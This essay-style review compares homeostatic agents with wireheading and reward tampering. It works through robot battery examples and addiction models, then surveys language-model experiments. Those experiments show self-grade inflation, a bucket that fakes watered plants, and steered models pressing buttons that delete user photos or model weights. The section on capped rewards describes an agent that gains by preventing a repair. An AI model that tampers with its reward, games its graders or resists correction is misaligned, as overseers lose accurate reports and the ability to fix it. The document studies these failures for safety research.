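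An agent can produce a fever without changing its set-point. Yoshida and colleagues describe fever as a detour under a fixed set-point, in a body that regulates both its temperature and its immune state. Raising the temperature increases the temperature deviation but helps to end the immune one. Suppose, for illustration, that an infection adds 5 to the total deviation at every step and lasts ten steps, while a fever adds another 2 per step but ends the infection after four. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deviations sum to about 32.6 without the fever and 24.1 with it, so an agent that plans ahead would choose the fever.

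An agent can also anticipate a disturbance with or without shifting its set-point. In the allostatic models that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, a predicted demand moves the set-point, and the resulting deviation prompts the body to act early. In their own model, the set-point stays fixed and the agent learns to act before the disturbance. Both could explain why rats warm themselves before an expected ethanol injection. But Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, whereas they read the allostatic theory as allowing only reflexes such as shivering.

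A machine that can plan temporary departures from fixed targets has less need to change the targets. But its designer has to include every variable that makes a departure worthwhile. An agent that regulated only its temperature, for example, would count a fever as entirely harmful, because it would not track the infection that the fever helps fight.

Some biological set-points may not be stored targets. On the "settling point" view, a stable level is where opposing processes balance, so a change in one of those processes can move it. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the mathematics is equivalent, since one can write down a drive function whose minimum lies at the settling point. That works for predicting behaviour, but "who moved the target?" is a poor question to ask about a body that has no stored target. The difficulty doesn't arise for a robot that stores its target in memory as the number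 80.

### Addiction as a displaced set-point

Addiction is the main example of a harmful shift in a set-point. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) divides earlier models into three families. In economic models, drugs are overvalued goods; in learning models, they distort the learning process; and in homeostatic models, they move set-points, which the user then needs drugs to reach.

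Koob and Le Moal (2001), in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis*, describe addiction as a spiral in which the brain's reward systems become steadily more dysregulated. They use this to explain why people remain vulnerable to relapse long after they stop taking a drug. *Impulsivity Derived From the Dark Side* takes two definitions from them: an allostatic state is a chronic deviation from the normal operating level, and allostatic load is the damage this deviation does over time. A review of stress and alcohol use disorders, *Overview*, describes the result as a "hedonic set point" that has drifted below the normal range. The term seems to mean the level at which a person's mood settles, which isn't necessarily a level the body tries to reach.

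*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that tries to keep an internal variable at a set-point. Each infusion of cocaine is rewarding because it quickly raises the variable towards the set-point, but the variable falls as the drug clears. Each infusion also raises the set-point a little, and abstinence slowly lowers it. The set-point stays between 100 and 200, and the variable starts each session at zero, so raising the set-point from 100 to 200 doubles the gap the agent has to close.

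The model reproduces an experiment in which rats could press a lever for cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day kept their intake low and stable. Rats with six hours a day gradually took more, until their intake was 200% greater than the one-hour group's. In the simulation, cocaine raises the set-point, which recovers fully in the 23 hours after a one-hour session but not in the 18 hours after a six-hour session. A higher set-point also takes more cocaine to maintain, because the body clears more of the drug when its concentration is higher. With three hours of access a day, the rise and the recovery cancel out, so Keramati and colleagues predict that this schedule would neither start nor reverse an escalation.

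Another prediction is that treatment can stop an agent from seeking the drug while its set-point stays high. After ten days in which the lever delivers nothing, the simulated agent stops pressing it even when an experimenter gives it a dose of cocaine. Once the lever works again, the agent's intake returns to the escalated level within one six-hour session.

Two of the model's predictions matched data from rats. The first was that agents with higher set-points start taking cocaine at smaller doses and reach higher maximum rates, and existing data from 17 rats showed this relationship. Keramati and colleagues also cut the dose from 1 mg to 0.125 mg partway through a session with 21 rats. As predicted, the rats responded with a short burst of infusions before settling down. The burst supports the claim that rats keep the drug's effect around a target, and the relationship in the 17 rats fits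 differences between individuals, which the model represents as different set-points, but neither result shows one animal's set-point changing.

Nobody has measured the shift directly, and Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that drug-taking is their only objective measure of the deviation. Their model also requires every animal that finds cocaine rewarding to have a deficit before its first dose. They suggest that barren laboratory housing causes this deficit, and cite the "Rat Park" experiment, in which rats in a large, enriched colony drank much less morphine than rats in ordinary cages.

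It is also unclear whether a set-point moves at all. The model equates a higher set-point with fewer dopamine D2 receptors. A set-point of 100 corresponds to a receptor level of 10, and 200 to a level of 5. But losing receptors looks at least as much like a sensor losing sensitivity. Keramati and colleagues think the regulated quantity is probably dopamine's effect on the activity of certain neurons, rather than dopamine itself. If the set-point for that activity stayed the same while dopamine became less effective, the animal would need more dopamine to reach it. The rats' behaviour could look the same either way, as it does with the palatable food.

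Even if the target does move in addiction, it moves in the opposite direction from the robot's. The robot moves its target towards its current state, and its drive disappears. In the cocaine model, the target moves away from the drug-free state, and the animal's drive grows. The animal takes the drug for immediate relief, and the higher target is a side effect. The model is therefore good evidence that a displaced target can keep harmful behaviour going, but it isn't an example of an agent moving its target to collect reward.

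### When a shift is legitimate

Candia-Rivera wants agents to recalibrate their internal parameters as conditions change, without compromising their core functions. Banning every set-point shift would prevent some of this recalibration as well as tampering. Designers therefore need a way to tell acceptable shifts from illegitimate ones.

A natural but imperfect test for tampering is whether the shift helps the agent survive. Fever and acclimatisation usually pass, and a robot that sets its target to an empty battery fails. But the test can wrongly fail shifts that serve other worthwhile goals. Keramati and Gutkin point out that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their offspring, and a bird that defends a smaller fat reserve while feeding its chicks isn't malfunctioning. A rescue robot might likewise be right to use its last charge to reach someone. The test can also pass tampering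 that happens to help survival. If a battery lasts longer when it is half full, a robot that lowers its target to 40 for an easy reward also prolongs its own life.

A stricter test measures the results of the shift against the old set-points. In the made-up fever example, the total deviation from the old targets falls, so the fever passes the test. Acclimatisation fails if only carbon dioxide is counted, but it can pass if oxygen is counted too. Lowering the robot's battery target from 80 to 40 fails, because the battery then stays further from 80.

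This test works only if the old set-points were right. In the cocaine model, an addicted animal's set-point is 200, so a return to 100 looks like a loss, because the animal would take less cocaine and stay further from 200. The test would therefore reject recovery as well as the start of the addiction. It would also stop a growing animal from adopting an adult's target weight.

Another test is whether a separate process made the shift, but a shift can pass this test and still be harmful. The reason for the test is that reward for lower drive gives an agent an incentive to move its own set-point, and a separate process need not receive that reward. A person doesn't decide to have a fever, for example, and a robot could leave its targets to a maintenance program that doesn't use reward. In the cocaine model, however, the slow process that raises the set-point is also separate from the agent's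 planning, and its result is harmful.

The philosopher Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, gives another reason for doubt. His example is Aesop's fox, which can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's false belief about the grapes is closer to a false reading than to a set-point shift. Its set-point would have shifted if it still knew the grapes were sweet but no longer cared for sweetness. Elster distrusts adaptive preferences because they form without the person choosing or noticing them, and he is less suspicious of deliberate efforts to shape one's own desires.

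The conflict eases if we ask why the shift happened, regardless of who or what caused it. The fox's taste changes because the change relieves its frustration, and the robot's target moves because the move lowers its drive, whereas a fever would develop even if it brought no relief. Asking whether a shift happens because it brings relief seems to me the most useful test for tampering, but it doesn't fully settle whether the shift is legitimate. The set-point in the cocaine model would also rise without bringing relief, yet it still does harm. Someone who gives up an impossible ambition for peace of mind does so for relief, and may be wise to.

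For machines, designers could decide which shifts they intend. This works for simulated needs with no physical quantity behind them, where little else could settle the matter. It can't explain how fever differs from addiction, since nobody designed either. It can also rule out useful changes. As a battery ages, a charge of 80 might start to damage it, and a robot that discovered this and lowered its set-point to 60 would be making a sensible correction its designer never considered.

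An agent can also exploit a shift that its designer intended. Suppose the designer has the robot lower its target to 40 whenever it is far from a charger, to prevent pointless searching. If the robot earns reward from the lower target, it can wander off to trigger the shift and get the reward. The rule still works as written, and the robot never edits the stored number directly. Checking the rule is therefore not enough if the agent controls the conditions that trigger it.

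Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing shows why a designer might want a rule that shifts the set-point. A satisficer looks for an option that meets its aspiration level, not for the best option. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Someone selling a house may start by asking for a high price and accept less after a month of poor offers. This is reasonable because the offers are evidence of what the house will fetch.

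A battery target that fell in the same way could leave the robot with too little charge. If the only chargers nearby stop at 60, the robot has good reason to stop trying for 80, but its next errand may still need 70. The robot would do better with separate numbers for the charge it needs and the charge it is currently trying to reach. It could then lower the second to 60 and still register that it was 10 short of what it needed.

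## How this compares with wireheading in standard reinforcement learning

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rats quickly became addicted to pressing and even forgot to eat and sleep, and that people with electrodes in their brains have shown similar effects.

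In the robot's chain from battery to learner, the current from the rat's lever would enter at the reward, bypassing the sensor, the estimate, the set-point and the drive. A hungry rat at the lever is still hungry, and its hunger signal still works, but it now has the current as an alternative reward to food. Interoceptive tampering happens earlier in the chain and makes the hunger seem to go away.

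The bonus, T, that Keramati and Gutkin add for very palatable food can also describe the electrode. Pressing the lever does nothing for the body, so K is zero and the reward is just T, however often the rat presses. Suppose a wire gives the robot a reward of 10 at every step while its battery drains by 1. The robot gets a net reward of 9 per step until the battery is empty, which totals about 88.7 after discounting, compared with 34.39 for charging. Docking at a dead charger was worth about 98.5 when the software never corrected its prediction. That form of artificial satiation behaves much like the electrode because it keeps producing reward while the need gets worse, whereas jamming the gauge produces a reward of 40 only once.

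### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) formalised the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. In their model, everything the agent observes first passes through a "delusion box", which initially leaves it unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, so it can act in the world while altering what it observes. Its reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of what it observes. The idealised agent weighs every computable world consistent with its observations so far. It doesn't know whether the box exists, but assigns a probability, P, to its existence.

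Let r be the average reward per step for honest work in a world that has a box. If the box exists, the agent can use it to get a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't, assume the worst, which is that trying to use it earns nothing. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. For honest work, make the opposite assumption, that in a world without a box the agent would earn the full reward of 1. Honest work is then worth at most

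P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent is bound to use the box once the least it can expect from the box exceeds the most it can expect without it:

P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold for P is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At P = 0.7, the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most 0.65, so the box is worth more. At P = 0.6, the box is worth at least 0.6 and honest work at most 0.7, so the argument doesn't establish which is worth more.

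Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent uses the box no later than this, and it could start much earlier. Suppose the agent loses nothing by trying the box, and honest work yields a reward of r whether or not a box exists. Trying the box then has an expected reward of P + (1 − P)r, which is more than r for any P above zero.

How much an agent gains from tampering depends on how well it is already doing. To put the robot on the same scale, let its reward at each step be 1 − D/80, which is 1 at the set-point and 0 when the battery is empty. A robot stuck at a charge of 40 gets 0.5 per step, so a working box would add 0.5. A robot that recharges whenever it falls to 75 gets about 0.97, so the box would add only about 0.03. If using the box reduced reward by 0.05 per step, the well-charged robot would leave it alone even if it were certain that the box worked, while the stuck robot would try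 it if it put the probability of the box working above one in ten.

Ring and Orseau's result also covers agents that don't try to maximize reward. One of their agents has a single goal that it can reach only once, and the goal's value halves with every step of delay. This agent uses the box if faking success is quicker than succeeding and likely enough to work. Suppose the robot's goal is to see a reading of 80. Charging takes four steps and is worth 1/16, while jamming the gauge takes one step and is worth 1/2 if it works. Jamming is therefore the better choice if its chance of working is above one in eight.

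An agent that earns reward for correct predictions also uses the box, because it can feed itself an input that is easy to predict. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking one avoids using the box constantly, because the box gives it no information about the outside world. None of these agents can die, though Ring and Orseau also model some that can.

The reward maximiser needs to replace only its reward, so it still sees the rest of the world. The goal seeker and the predictor have to replace their other observations too, so they no longer see the world, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to human drug use. A self-regulating agent can end up in either position. The robot still knows its true charge if it lowers its set-point, but not if it jams the gauge.

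### Changing the rule or changing its input

The delusion box changes what the agent sees. An agent might also be able to change how its program scores what it sees. Everitt and colleagues call this reward-function tampering and distinguish it from tampering with the reward function's input.

They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. In one version, two tiles control the reward rule. Standing on one switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1, and standing on the other does the same for diamonds. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both to +1 and collect everything. In the other version, the rule counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view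 with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues count only some of these influences as tampering. An agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows, which is harmless. An agent tampers with its input when it pushes the relationship between the world and the observation outside the range the designer intended. It tampers with the rule when it breaks a condition the designer relied on, for instance by walking around a user who would have corrected the rule.

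The division sorts most of what a self-regulating robot could do to its interoceptive channel:

| What the robot does | Where it interferes | Kind of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Jams the gauge or overwrites its reading | Sensor | Reward-input tampering |
| Docks at a charger that is already dead | Estimate | Disputed |
| Cuts the power to a working charger, then docks there | Estimate | Reward-input tampering |
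| Changes the stored 80 to 40 | Set-point | Reward-function tampering |
| Replaces the drive formula | Drive | Reward-function tampering |
| Writes a number into the reward signal, as the electrode does | Reward | Reward-function tampering |

The electrode belongs in the last row because Everitt and colleagues include changes to the rule's output as well as to the rule itself.

A set-point shift counts as function tampering because the target is one of the constants in the reward rule. In the level form, the rule is −|80 − h|, where h is the estimated charge. Changing the 80 to 40 produces a different rule, which scores the same charge differently. The classification depends on how the designer divides up the software. If a fixed program reads both the estimate and the target from memory and subtracts one from the other, the same edit changes an input to the program.

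There is still a practical reason to group the target with the rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that engineers can test a reward program on any input, whereas the link between the world and that input is harder to test. An engineer can check whether the target is still 80 by feeding the robot's reward program a reading of 40 and looking at the result, but has to examine the battery to find out whether the gauge has jammed.

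Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, applied the same division to agents with a homeostatic reward. The agents had to solve small grid puzzles by finding a key and unlocking a door. They also had three numerical needs, which grew over time and which they could reduce by seeing something new, picking things up and opening doors. In some runs, an extra action set all three needs to zero. Metoyer classes this as input tampering because the action changes the inputs to the reward rule but not the rule itself. But like the simulated nutrients discussed earlier, these numbers don't measure a battery or a body, so it isn't obvious what a need of zero would misreport. The label makes sense if each need is supposed to record what the agent has done in the puzzle.

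Artificial satiation is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues distinguish input tampering, in which an agent interferes with the information a reward rule receives, from ordinary gaming, in which the agent leaves that information alone but visits a state that the rule overvalues. A robot that docks at a dead charger seems to be gaming the rule, because the charger was dead before the robot arrived.

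The argument for calling this input tampering is that the robot's own behaviour causes the rule to receive false information about the battery. Everitt and colleagues say that most people would count putting a picture in front of a camera as input tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. The contact sensor at the dead charger is similarly accurate but misleading.

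Other researchers define wireheading differently. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) reserve the term for interference with the measurement process. Their examples of reward hacking, the broader practice of exploiting flaws in a reward, include a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Yet this example is very similar to that of the picture in front of the camera.

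Gaming and tampering differ in who made the cue misleading. The robot that finds a dead charger is gaming, because it exploits a link that was already broken. If it cuts the power to a working charger, it breaks the link itself, which is tampering. It could have a motive to do so, since a dead charger can earn it more than a working one. The gripper also tampered when it created its own misleading view. The distinction matters little to the robot's designer, though, because software that checked the gauge after docking would handle both cases. Changes to the rule need other remedies, and Everitt and colleagues propose separate ones for each kind of tampering.

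### What changes when the reward has a target

A standard reinforcement learning agent always does better with more reward. Africa and Ting prove that this kind of reward can make tampering the best policy from every state. They assume that tampering always produces the maximum reward of 1, and that every honest action has an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, tampering at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If r is 0.5, taking one honest step and then tampering forever is worth at most 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Each honest step lowers the expected reward for that step by at least 1 − r, so the best policy never includes one.

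A self-regulating agent doesn't fit the second assumption. When the robot's charge drifts from 81 to 80, its drive is zero and it gets the maximum reward with an accurate gauge, so tampering at that moment would gain it nothing. But if the robot starts with a low battery, jamming the gauge would earn it more reward than charging.

Metoyer found that this theoretical difference may not help an agent that is still learning. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer sampled for each puzzle, some route to the solution earned more than any policy that left the puzzle unsolved, including abandoning the task for the reset action. But agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved one of the puzzles in only 2 of 80 runs when they had the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their choices stayed close to random when they had the reset action, so Metoyer describes the result as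 a failure to learn the task. This is a safer reading than saying the agents learned to tamper.

A self-regulating agent's needs also come back, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent may have to tamper with its reward only once. If that agent replaces its reward rule with one that always returns the maximum, it doesn't need to tamper again. If the robot overwrites one reading and the gauge keeps working, the next reading is correct again. If the robot lowers its target from 80 to 40, its charge falls to 39 a step later, and it has to lower the target again or accept a growing drive. It can avoid repeated tampering only by making a lasting change, such as jamming the gauge.

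Metoyer's agents pressed the reset more often when their needs grew faster. At the slower rate, they typically pressed it on 6 to 10% of steps, and at four times that rate on 19 to 27%. An agent choosing at random would have pressed it on 14%. A designer is more likely to notice something an agent does on every fifth step than a single change to the code.

The number of variables can also matter. A standard agent has one reward signal, so changing that signal is enough to wirehead. Suppose the robot also has to control its temperature, and that its drive is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps (m = n = 2). If the battery is 40 from its set-point and the temperature is 30 from its own, the drive is 50. Hiding the battery's shortage reduces the drive to 30 and earns 20, half of what it earned when the battery was the only variable. It also raises the reward for correcting the temperature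 from 10 to 30. A robot that falsifies one reading could therefore start to take better care of its other needs.

When their needs grew quickly, some of Metoyer's agents that had no reset action repeatedly picked up and dropped a key. This kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, and the agents lost between 1.27 and 1.54 in homeostatic reward per episode. They learned the habit even though neglecting the other needs lowered their reward. Having several needs also gives no protection against an agent that can change the combined drive, or that can reset every need with one action, as Metoyer's tampering agents could.

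The last difference is that a robot needs its charge and an accurate reading of it, while a game-playing program runs just as well with a false score as with a true one. Everitt and colleagues note that the need for accurate information can also discourage ordinary agents from tampering. If an agent and its reward rule share observations, faking them deprives the agent of information it could use, but this deterrent disappears if their observations are separate. So a designer who gives the reward rule its own copy of the battery reading may unintentionally make tampering less harmful to the robot, because the robot can falsify that copy and navigate by the original.

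### Language models that grade themselves

Language models have no battery, but developers increasingly have them judge their own work. If a model's judgement affects its reward, the model can tamper with that judgement. Africa and Ting tested this by using reinforcement learning to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence.

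The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, an external measure of the quality of the model's answer set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

The effect was largest for summaries. Llama's summaries scored about 0.20 in the control condition. When Llama's own grade set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries scored about 0.05. The average grade exceeded the average quality by about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but got 75% of the answers right, so a model can tamper and still do the task.

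Control over the reward explains only part of the inflation. In the honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. Some of that may come from the external measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is more informative than either figure alone.

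In this experiment, raising the grade is like pressing the lever, because the grade is the reward. Training made high grades more common because they earned more reward, and this didn't require the models to understand the arrangement or plan to exploit it. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce wireheading in a language model when the opportunity is this direct. However, both models are small by current standards, and the researchers built the opportunity into the task.

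### Faking observations and removing unpleasant states

A game about watering tomatoes comes closer to sensor falsification. The agent is supposed to water the plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The "observed" score counts the plants that appear watered, and the "hidden" score counts those that really are. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted this game and eight others to text and tried them on four language models, without training the models on the games or telling them the aim.

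| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the false view. That is reasonable, but the scores can't show why a model used the bucket. Even GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the available observed score, which is low for a model trying to exploit the bucket. Models also misread these games. In another game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked onto a tile that could shut it down because it mistook the tile for something to collect. A similar mistake could lead a model to the bucket.

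Training on the game might have settled the question, since a model that learned to go to the bucket more and more often would be responding to the reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, but on four of the other games. In a boat race, training raised the observed reward to about 22 but left the hidden score near zero, because the models moved back and forth over one rewarding tile without completing laps. The models gamed the reward without altering their observations.

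Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closer to giving a language model the equivalent of an electrode. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. They got the pattern by comparing the activity of OLMo-2-32B on passages describing pleasant and unpleasant states of mind, and could use it to push the model in either direction. They first let the model write while being steered, presenting the steering as an unexplained "adjustment". Then they gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to remove it. The model had eight opportunities to use the tools in each conversation, and there were 200 conversations per condition.

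It seldom chose the pleasant state. At full strength, it applied the positive adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% without steering, a difference that could easily be chance. But it often removed the unpleasant state. It used the removal tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% at half strength, compared with 4 to 5% under positive steering and 7% when the pattern was random. This looks more like the behavior of the thirsty animals described earlier, which act to stop the stimulation of their thirst neurons, than that of a rat at the lever.

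Calling this wireheading would be a stretch. The steering was not a reward, and it did not measure anything the model needed. Removing it returned the model to its normal state, which is closer to repairing a sensor than to tampering with one. The model could also see the text it had written under steering, so it may have used the tool because that text had turned gloomy, regardless of what the steering did to it internally.

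A related experiment is another reason for caution. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 models with a pattern that represents pain and gave them buttons described as having various effects. The steered models chose buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering. They did this even when the button offered them nothing in return. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mostly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm, and that the models were not mainly trying to escape the state. Berg and Kaiser's comparison with random patterns rules out some explanations of this kind, but covers only one model.

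Berg and Kaiser also describe an experiment by Black and Bloom, who gave two Qwen3 models tools to steer themselves towards states such as calm or focus. The models didn't usually use them during tasks, but sometimes did after a simulated user repeatedly rejected their work.

### Budgets, energy and context

A language-model agent's closest equivalent to a battery gauge is a count of its remaining resources, such as its budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or the free space in its context (the text it can take into account at once). There seems to be no published test in which an agent could alter its own budget, energy or context gauge, although a thorough search might find one.

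Some experiments have part of what such a test would need. *BAGEN* (2026) examines whether agents can accurately estimate how many tokens the rest of a task will take. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents live in a simulated world where they use up energy and eat to regain it. The program displays their remaining energy and lifetime, and they die when either runs out. The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also die when their energy reaches zero, and they use two units to move and one to stay still. Both simulated worlds give agents a need and a reason to meet it, but tampering would also require a displayed number that could differ from the true one.

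Researchers could build such a test by keeping a true count of tokens out of the agent's reach and showing the agent a second count, stored in a file it can edit. An edit alone would prove little, since the agent might be correcting an error or tidying up. To find out whether the reward matters, researchers could adapt Africa and Ting's comparison between grades that count and grades that don't. They could give every agent the same access to the file but let the displayed count affect the reward in only half of the runs. If agents in those runs learned to inflate the count more than the others did, the reward would be the likely reason.

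## Whether a capped reward removes the motive to tamper

A robot that has charged its battery to its set-point of 80 gains nothing by charging it further. This suggests that self-regulating agents may be safe, because once they have enough, they can't get more reward and so have no reason to go to extremes for it. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas has argued this in several essays and a set of tests for AI agents.

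### The argument from having enough

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, starts from the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that keeps making paperclips at the expense of everything else because one more is always an improvement. With a target of 100 paperclips, the same AI would make about 100 and stop. Pihlakas would give an AI many objectives of this kind and penalise it for missing any target in either direction:

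reward = −[w₁(s₁ − h₁)² + w₂(s₂ − h₂)² + …]

As before, s is a set-point and h the current value, and each weight w sets the importance of one objective. Because the gaps are squared, one gap of 10 lowers the reward as much as four gaps of 5. If the weights are equal, the agent gains most by working on whichever objective is furthest from its target, and it can't make up for a lack of water by eating more. Pihlakas expects an agent that has met all its targets to stay idle and to have little reason to resist when people give it new ones.

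Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. He thinks they also weaken the effect of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He claims that specification gaming (meeting the letter of an objective but not its purpose) "should not be possible" in his test environments, because the agent has several objectives and gains less and less from pursuing any one of them.

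Pihlakas is writing about extreme behaviour in general. To show that an agent has no motive to tamper with its internal sensors or set-points, the argument would need four premises:

1. The agent's total reward has a cap, which tampering cannot raise.
2. Honest regulation can earn as much reward as tampering.
3. Tampering takes at least as much effort as honest regulation.
4. The agent learns to do whatever earns it the most reward.

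The premise about effort is doubtful, because jamming a gauge or overwriting a stored number may take far less work than finding a charger. An agent that wants to do just enough and then rest would prefer the easier route, so the idleness that makes it unlikely to seize the world's resources could make it more likely to tamper. The other three premises are harder to assess.

### Why no policy earns more than the starting drive

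Under the difference form, the total reward can't exceed the starting drive. This cap follows from the same sum that proves Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence result.

Metoyer proves a version of this for an episode that ends after T steps. The discounted total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1) D_T

The last term accounts for any drive left at the end, and it can only lower the total, so the cap still holds. For example, if the robot starts at a charge of 40 and stops after two steps on the charger, its drives are 40, 30 and 20. The formula gives 40 − 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 20 = 19, which is the sum of the two rewards, 10 and 9.

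The proof does not depend on how the drive fell. A robot that jams its gauge at 80 replaces the true gaps in the series with zeros, and the formula still holds. The cap therefore limits the reward from tampering as well as from charging, whereas the electrode in the previous section gave the robot a new reward at every step.

The cap holds only if each step begins with the same drive at which the last one ended. Some of the reward rules discussed earlier break this condition, so their rewards have no cap even though they are called homeostatic. A robot that computes its reward from a predicted gain can collect 98.5 at a dead charger, and one that scores each step against a single set-point can earn 80 per round by moving its target back and forth.

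Pihlakas's formula is a level form, so this proof doesn't apply to it. Its reward is also capped, at zero for every step, but penalties can accumulate. For the robot with a charge stuck at 40, they came to 400 after discounting. An upper limit on reward is a poor guide to how much an agent would gain by escaping a penalty.

### What the cap leaves open

An agent whose only reward is homeostatic earns exactly the cap if its tampering is instant and lasting. The robot earns 40 by jamming the gauge and 34.39 by charging. The difference of 5.61 is the discounted reward it loses because charging takes time. Any honest method that needs more than one step has the same disadvantage, so the premise that an agent can earn as much honestly as by tampering is false here, though the gap is small.

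The size of jamming's advantage depends on discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99, jamming is worth 40 and the climb to 80 is worth 39.40. Without discounting, both are worth 40, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

A fully charged robot has less to gain from tampering, but the gain isn't zero. Its battery keeps leaking, and even the sensible policy of letting the charge fall to 75 and then charging to 85 leaves it slightly off target most of the time. At γ = 0.9, the robot loses about 2.8 this way from the moment it reaches 80, and a permanent jam would prevent that loss. Pihlakas notes that a need can be bounded at any one time but unbounded over time, as when a person who has had enough novelty for today wants more tomorrow. An agent with such needs stays idle only until they return.

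The argument about low stakes is strongest when the agent is patient. If a standard agent earns 0.5 per step by honest work and 1 by tampering, tampering raises its total discounted reward by 5 at γ = 0.9 and by 50 at γ = 0.99. For the robot with a charge of 40, counting all its later top-ups, the advantage of jamming falls from about 7.4 to 3.2 over the same change in γ. With a one-time penalty of 8 for jamming, the robot would do better to charge in both cases, whereas the patient standard agent would tamper under any such penalty below 50.

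The motive to tamper grows when honest regulation is impossible. If every charger is broken, a robot that does nothing loses 9.85 as its battery runs down, while jamming still earns 40. Pihlakas also warns that a target the agent can never reach will take up all of its attention, because it is always the furthest from being met. He suggests that agents must sometimes abandon such targets, but an agent allowed to do so needs a way to tell a hopeless target from an inconvenient one. One of the open challenges he lists is getting an agent to accept changes to its set-points without causing them itself.

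A capped reward can also leave the robot with a motive to resist repairs. Suppose the robot jams its gauge on the first step and a technician fixes it on the tenth, when the true charge is 30. The computed drive jumps from 0 to 50, so the robot loses 50 on that step, and it then spends five steps charging to 80. After discounting, its total is 34.91, still slightly more than the 34.39 for charging straight away, but it would earn a further 5.09 by preventing the repair. This motive is small, but it conflicts with Pihlakas's expectation that a satisfied agent will let people intervene, because an agent satisfied by a false reading loses reward when the reading is corrected.

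Developers could also try to keep an agent satisfied so that it has little to gain by cheating. In the robot's case, this would mean keeping the battery full. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for AIs with unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, and suggests that it might notably reduce reward hacking. The paper cautions that satisfied AIs might try less hard, that more ambitious goals might become their main motive, and that the approach would stop being safe for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

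### Making honest work worth more

A homeostatic reward alone can't make real charging earn more than jamming the gauge if the jam is instant, lasting and carries no penalty, because the jam already earns the cap. Adding a reward for a task that needs real charge can. Suppose the robot earns 20 for delivering a parcel, needs a charge of at least 75 to lift it, and takes one step to deliver it. A robot that only jams its gauge earns 40. One that charges for four steps and delivers the parcel on the fifth earns 46.86, including a small loss for the charge it uses. With these numbers, charging and delivering earns more than only jamming the gauge whenever the delivery reward is above about 9.6.

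But the robot's third option is to jam its gauge first, charge for four steps anyway and then deliver the parcel, for a total of 51.81. The task reward gives it a reason to charge but not to leave the gauge alone. The one-step delay would lose the robot more reward than the jam adds only if the parcel were worth more than roughly 95.

This example assumes that the robot can still charge properly with a jammed gauge, for instance by counting steps. If it needs the reading to know when to stop charging, jamming the gauge also puts the parcel at risk. A task reward therefore discourages tampering with the channel to the extent that the task depends on the channel working.

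### Whether learners find the balance

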